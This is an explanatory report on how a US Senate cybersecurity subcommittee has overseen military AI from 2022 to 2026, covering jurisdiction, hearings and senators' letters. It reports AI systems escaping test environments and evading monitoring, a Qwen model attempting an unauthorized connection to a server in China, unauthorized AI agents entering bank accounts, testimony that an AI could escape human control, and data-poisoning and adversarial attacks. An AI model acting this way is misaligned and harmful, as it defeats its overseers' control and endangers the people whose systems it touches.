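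The fiscal 2027 summary keeps the longer heading. It lists the review process for autonomous weapons, a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (which can carry out tasks with some independence), and security standards for those agents. A fourth provision would require an assessment of whether relying on AI erodes essential military skills. The two items under Emerging Threats request briefings, one on using AI to detect biological threats and the other on expanding the department's use of AI and advanced software.

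The fiscal 2027 provisions were not yet law when the committee finished its work. It approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY '27 NDAA With 'Right to Repair' Reform*, compared with 26–1 a year earlier. The bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026), went onto the Senate's calendar on 15 June. In July the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) was still tracking it alongside the House bill, H.R. 8800.

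### Shared members

The Emerging Threats Subcommittee has also held hearings on AI. In March 2019 it heard testimony on the department's AI initiatives from the heads of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology. DARPA's deputy director also testified. The subcommittee was the natural panel for the subject then because the department still treated AI mainly as a new technology to develop.

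The division between the two subcommittees matters less because they share many members. In the 119th Congress, the Emerging Threats Subcommittee's chair, Joni Ernst, and ranking member, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, both sit on the Cybersecurity Subcommittee, whose own leaders, Rounds and Rosen, sit on Emerging Threats. Gillibrand also belongs to both, so at least five of the Cybersecurity Subcommittee's nine members serve on the two panels. They can raise the same AI program in either subcommittee, though each chair decides which hearings to schedule.

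### How the House does it

The House Armed Services Committee assigns both AI and cyber to its Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. The subcommittee's written jurisdiction covers artificial intelligence, cyber operations, cyber forces, information technology, science and technology, and policy on buying software. It combines nearly all of the Senate Cybersecurity Subcommittee's work with the research part of the Senate Emerging Threats Subcommittee's work.

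In the House, one subcommittee handles several matters that are hard to assign in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a package of amendments to that year's defense bill, included technical corrections to the law on the CDAO's chief and an amendment requiring a briefing to Congress if the department changed its directive on autonomous weapons. The subcommittee's section of the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* begins with research and development, which in the Senate would mostly fall to the Emerging Threats subcommittee.

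The House subcommittee's jurisdiction does not list intelligence or special operations, however, so another panel can still claim AI used for those purposes.

### One home for AI, or several?

The committee does not explain in its summaries why it divides military AI between the two subcommittees as it does, so the arguments for and against putting one subcommittee in charge are mostly inferences from these cases. The closest to a stated argument is McCain and his allies' warning in 2016 and 2017 about divided oversight of cyber, which applies fairly well to AI.

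A single subcommittee would more easily notice problems that affect several programs. The same commercial model may help a supply clerk, an intelligence analyst and a cyber operator, so a security flaw in it could affect all three. One panel could question the company about the flaw and follow up, and its members would get better at asking technical questions. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that AI is a single subject. A senator who learns how to test an office chatbot does not learn much about whether an autonomous submarine is worth buying. Unless the panel also took over submarine funding, it would have little control over that decision.

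Dividing AI by use avoids that difficulty. The Seapower Subcommittee already knows what the Navy needs from a submarine, and it can recommend cutting the funding if the AI doesn't work. But this approach depends on every subcommittee finding the time and expertise to examine AI properly. It also leaves no subcommittee clearly responsible for rules that apply to every program, such as security standards for AI models. The Airland and Seapower subcommittees would have had little reason to write the department-wide provisions in the fiscal 2026 law.

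A mixture seems better than either pure version, and the committee is already close to one. It puts most general AI rules with cybersecurity and leaves many particular weapons and research programs with the panels that know them. The written jurisdictions don't yet reflect this division. Adding AI policy and the CDAO to the Cybersecurity Subcommittee's jurisdiction would fix most of the problem without taking weapons or DARPA from other subcommittees. Leaving the wording alone probably does little harm while the same senators lead and sit on both panels, but new subcommittee assignments in early 2027 could reduce that overlap.

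## What the subcommittee has done on AI, from 2022 to 2026

The Cybersecurity Subcommittee held open hearings mainly about artificial intelligence in May 2022, April 2023 and March 2025, and AI also came up at hearings on other subjects in early 2026. Senators spent most of their time on AI discussing how it could help the military attack and defend computer networks and how adversaries could use it, and much less on whether AI systems are safe. Mike Rounds, the chair, raised both subjects in letters to the White House in October and November 2026, but he wrote them with a senator from another committee, not on behalf of the subcommittee.

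### May 2022: AI in cyber operations

Joe Manchin, then the chair, opened the hearing on 3 May 2022 by saying that the country had too few trained cybersecurity workers. With China's population four times as large, he saw automation as the only way to keep up. He thought the Defense Department's direct investment in AI for cyber operations was lagging. He also pointed to Russia's SolarWinds operation, which compromised thousands of networks through one company's software. The hackers had to work by hand and could exploit only some of those networks, but he said that with AI they could exploit all of them.

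The witnesses were Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI work; and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Rounds asked them to explain AI at a kindergarten level so he could describe it to other senators. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), Lohn answered that people write the rules of an ordinary program, while a machine learning system learns its rules from many examples.

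Horvitz said the world was short of nearly three million cybersecurity professionals, and that AI could detect attacks on a scale people could not manage by hand. In Ukraine, a Microsoft model had detected new malware that resembled a Russian group's earlier work and was designed to wipe computers' drives. The company sent out a patch and alerts. Horvitz had little information about anyone using AI in real cyberattacks, and Lohn thought this was because attackers could already do most of the work with ordinary automation.

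Lohn wanted the government to revive DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which fully automated systems defended themselves while breaking into one another. The winner played against top human teams the next day and came last, though it was ahead of some of them at times. Lohn said the United States had not held another such contest, while China had held at least seven. He told Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that tens of millions of dollars would be enough to continue the effort.

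He said developers often have a fix ready before they disclose a flaw, but companies are slow to install it because it might break their systems. He warned that if AI found flaws and wrote fixes faster, but companies still installed them slowly, the world could become more dangerous. Rounds made much the same argument to the White House in 2026.

Horvitz and Lohn also described attacks on AI systems themselves. Researchers had altered a picture of a stop sign with dots too fine for people to see, and an AI system classified it as a yield sign. Attackers could also poison or steal a model's training data. Lohn worried that if China came to supply the best models and tools, the Defense Department would have to choose between the most capable systems and the most trustworthy ones.

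Rounds asked the witnesses to grade the department's use of AI. Horvitz gave most of the country "a D, maybe a C minus" for falling so far short of what AI made possible, but declined to call the department a failure. Lohn thought a D was too low. Moore gave no grade, but worried that the department's new AI chief would not get enough support to change how it worked. Horvitz and Moore, whose employers, Microsoft and Google, sell cloud services, recommended moving from old in-house computers to the cloud. Lohn agreed that old systems are hard to patch.

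### April 2023: guardrails and the question of a pause

By the next AI hearing, on 19 April 2023, ChatGPT had drawn much more public attention to AI. Manchin compared AI to the early internet, which he thought Congress had regulated too little and too late, and asked how to avoid repeating the mistake. He most feared fabricated evidence, such as a video of someone doing something they never did or of a country declaring a war that never happened.

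Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, gave the most detailed answer. He wanted a licensing system that would stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability and require security guarantees before deployment. He said the government could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report large training runs. He wanted defense contracts to require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and to require AI developers to protect their models from theft.

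The other two witnesses were more concerned with getting AI to the military. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, complained that the department could not run any leading language model on its secret networks. He wanted it to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on capabilities "that will terrify our adversaries." Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the defense technology company Shift5, said most major weapons systems were not ready for AI. He said most of the data they generated was lost before anyone collected it, and contractors sometimes withheld data from the government. Both companies stood to gain if the department bought more of this technology, though that doesn't make the gaps they described less real.

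Rounds then raised a recent open letter in which AI experts and industry leaders had called for a pause in AI development. He gave his own view before asking for theirs, saying that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us." All three witnesses advised against a pause, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

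- Matheny thought an international pause that anyone could verify was "close to impossible," and it was unclear what democracies would do with the time.
- Sankar asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days," apart from the advantage lost to an adversary.
- Lospinoso said that other countries would keep going, and that the United States would give up its influence over the ethics of AI.

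Later, when Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to improve their security so that adversaries could not steal their models. This argument doesn't depend on China agreeing to stop, because a lab whose model is stolen loses much of its lead anyway. No senator followed up on it, and Schmitt soon told the witnesses that there would not be a pause.

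Manchin asked the three witnesses to send ideas within 30 or 60 days so the subcommittee could start working out how to legislate. The published transcript includes no replies, and the defense bill the committee approved that summer contains little that resembles their main proposals. Its watermarking prize fits Manchin's fear of fabricated videos, but nothing under cybersecurity in the bill's summary resembles Matheny's licensing system. The fiscal 2026 defense law does include something similar to his proposal to put security requirements into contracts. Nothing in the public record links either provision to the hearing.

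### March 2025: closed doors, then five problems

On 25 March 2025, with Rounds chairing again, senators met in private with Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO. In the open session afterward, he and Jacky Rosen, the ranking member, questioned outside experts and suppliers: Jim Mitre of RAND, Dan Tadross of the data company Scale AI, and David Ferris of the AI developer Cohere. The officials responsible for the military's own AI spoke only in the private session.

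Mitre talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. The transcript, published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, gives his five problems for national security:

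1. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon. One example was a first cyber strike so effective that the victim could not strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power more gradually. Mitre thought that adopting a technology widely usually matters more than inventing it first.
3. It might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons, including destructive malware.
4. It might act on its own. A system good at programming could break out of its restrictions, operate across cyberspace and escape human control.
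5. The race to build it might cause a conflict before anyone succeeds, if a country misread a rival's progress and struck first.

Mitre did not put a probability on any of these. He called AGI's arrival plausible and its consequences serious enough to plan for. Rounds asked how the country could keep the dangers in mind when it could not risk slowing down. Mitre suggested that the government follow the technology closely, experiment with it, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control. He later said that weapons might need kill switches. Neither senator asked him specifically about a system escaping human control.

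Tadross said that China had spent at least $1.2 billion on data labeling the year before, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Labeling means having people tag images, text or other material so that a model can learn from it. He also said that China's military had issued 81 contracts to language model companies in the first half of 2024. In his view, China led on data, the two countries were level on algorithms, and the United States was still ahead on computing power.

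These figures warrant caution because Tadross was asking the department to invest more in labeled data, which Scale AI sells. In his spoken testimony, he did not give a source for them or say whether they included private companies. He also said that the department had launched no new AI program in nearly a decade, although he had helped set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center while a Marine. He may have meant a formal weapons or software program, but the claim sounds broader.

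Rosen worried most that the military was adopting AI "without guardrails." She wanted limits on what AI could do, benchmarks to test it, and a shared vocabulary that Congress could use for oversight. The witnesses said more about the tests than the limits. Tadross and Ferris warned that models can do misleadingly well on public tests, partly because the tests were in their training data, and recommended custom tests. Mitre left the question of regulation to the government. When Ferris said he wanted to "lean into the agility," Rosen replied that people's lives were at stake.

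Rounds asked how far the military could take people out of decisions. Some ship defenses already fire automatically once a person has armed them, because an incoming missile may leave less than a minute to respond. Tadross said those systems follow clear triggers, and giving AI the same job would require much more testing and regular retraining. Rosen was uneasy about leaving people out and asked, if machines were going to make all the choices, "why not just create a grand video game and save lives?"

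### Early 2026: AI at other hearings

On 28 January 2026 the subcommittee held a hearing on how the military recruits and trains its cyber forces. Lieutenant General Hartman, still Cyber Command's acting head, said in his opening statement that the command was already using AI to detect threats, automate some defenses, plan operations and reduce analysts' workloads (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). His account differed sharply from Manchin's complaint in 2022, but he was describing his own command and gave no figures for how well the tools worked.

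The hearing on 24 March 2026 was about the security of defense networks. AI came up mostly because of the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had signed a memo ordering the removal of its products from defense systems within 180 days.

Jack Reed, the full committee's ranking member, came to question Davies about it. He said the law required the department to send Congress a summary of the risk and explain why less drastic measures would not work. The committee had received neither, though the department had filed documents with a court in California. She insisted that the department had followed the law, and would not discuss the reasons during a lawsuit. Rounds checked with his staff and confirmed that the committee did not have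 the notification.

Reed also asked whether the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. Davies answered that "the use of the system is active right now," and Reed found it odd to keep using a product that the department considered a risk. Davies replied that the department would not disrupt its forces in the middle of operations, so it had allowed some exceptions and time to replace the product. Rounds was gentler, stressing how much the department relied on Anthropic and asking whether negotiations could continue. He said the subcommittee would want the details in a classified setting.

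The exchange in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026) is probably the clearest example of AI oversight in these five hearings. The senators asked about a particular decision and whether the department had obeyed a particular law, and the Republican chair confirmed a Democrat's complaint about a Republican administration. But they did not get the explanation they wanted in public.

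Rosen then asked how the department protected AI systems and their data from tampering. Davies pointed to a risk management handbook that her office had published in July 2025. A closed session followed.

### The letters to the White House

Rounds went further in two letters he sent with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The first went on 13 October 2026 to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on superintelligence, and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. The letter was largely about the safety of AI systems themselves. Companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's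 *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That total covers many kinds of behavior, so it is not a good measure of how many incidents were serious.

The two senators wanted better federal safety standards and independent testing of advanced models by government laboratories and qualified outsiders. They also wanted agencies to make more use of AI for defense, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

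Their second letter, dated 17 November, concentrated on cyberattacks. The text published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) gives four reasons for urgency:

- AI had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. Some governments and companies had shut down their sites to fix them.
- Major American banks had found unauthorized AI agents getting into customers' accounts, and could not always tell whether the customer had sent them.
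- A series of cyberattacks in Japan had caused large data leaks.
- In a test by Cohere, a Chinese-developed Qwen model had tried to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China.

The Qwen example is the weakest of the four. The senators acknowledged that it did not prove malicious intent, and Cohere, whose representative had testified to Rounds in 2025, competes with Chinese developers. The senators' broader argument was the one Lohn made in 2022, that AI can find flaws and help attackers exploit them faster than organizations can install fixes.

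They asked the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for defensive AI tools, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help banks, hospitals and utilities adopt them. They also wanted security standards for AI agents and a "national cyber defense grand challenge" to shorten the time between finding a flaw and protecting against it (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). The challenge resembles the contest Lohn had wanted to revive.

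Greig and Smalley reported that Clayton had not commented on the letter by 18 November. But on 17 November he had blamed recent outages at banks, airlines and technology companies on the rush to install patches, some of which had not gone as expected.

Rounds signed as an individual senator. Cantwell does not sit on the Armed Services Committee, and most of the agencies they named are civilian and outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction. The White House had no legal duty to do what they asked.

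### Has the focus on AI grown?

The subcommittee's founders did not mention AI in 2017, so AI has certainly become more important to the panel since then. The hearings from 2022 onward are weaker evidence that its importance has kept growing.

| Date | Main subject | Senators present | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | AI in cyber operations | 7 | Two companies, one university center |
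| 19 April 2023 | AI in defense operations | 5 | Two companies, RAND |
| 25 March 2025 | AI for cyber capabilities | 2 | Two companies, RAND |
| 28 January 2026 | Cyber forces | 4 | Three defense officials |
| 24 March 2026 | Defense networks | 3 | Two defense officials |

The subcommittee held one AI hearing in each of the 117th, 118th and 119th Congresses, a steady pace. In the 119th, AI was the main subject of one of at least four open hearings, including a budget hearing in April 2025. Attendance at the AI hearings dropped from seven senators to two, and their length from 82 minutes to 58. I would not read much into attendance, since senators come and go and the 2025 hearing followed a closed one on the same subject.

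AI has become a more visible part of the subcommittee's other work. It came up at both 2026 hearings but was not the main subject of either, and the committee now puts most department-wide AI rules under cybersecurity in its defense bills. The subcommittee's interest in AI began before 2022. Manchin said in 2023 that the subcommittee had supported creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up through the fiscal 2019 defense law.

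Any count of the subcommittee's work on AI is uncertain because some meetings were closed. Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO could discuss real operations and failures in private in March 2025, but the public cannot tell whether senators pressed them on safety or only on speed. Witnesses at the open AI hearings represented a narrow range of views. Six of the nine worked for technology companies, and none was a serving official.

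Most of the open testimony treated AI as a tool for cyber operations or a threat in an enemy's hands. Protecting AI from attackers also came up regularly. Horvitz gave the example of an altered stop sign, Matheny worried about stolen models, and Rosen asked about tampering. The hearings included much less discussion of AI that acts against its users' intentions without any attacker involved. Mitre raised this problem in 2025, and Rosen's questions about guardrails came close to it, but it was not the main subject of any of the three AI hearings. Rounds gave it more attention in the letter he and Cantwell sent to the White House in October, but that letter relied mainly on civilian agencies to do the testing.
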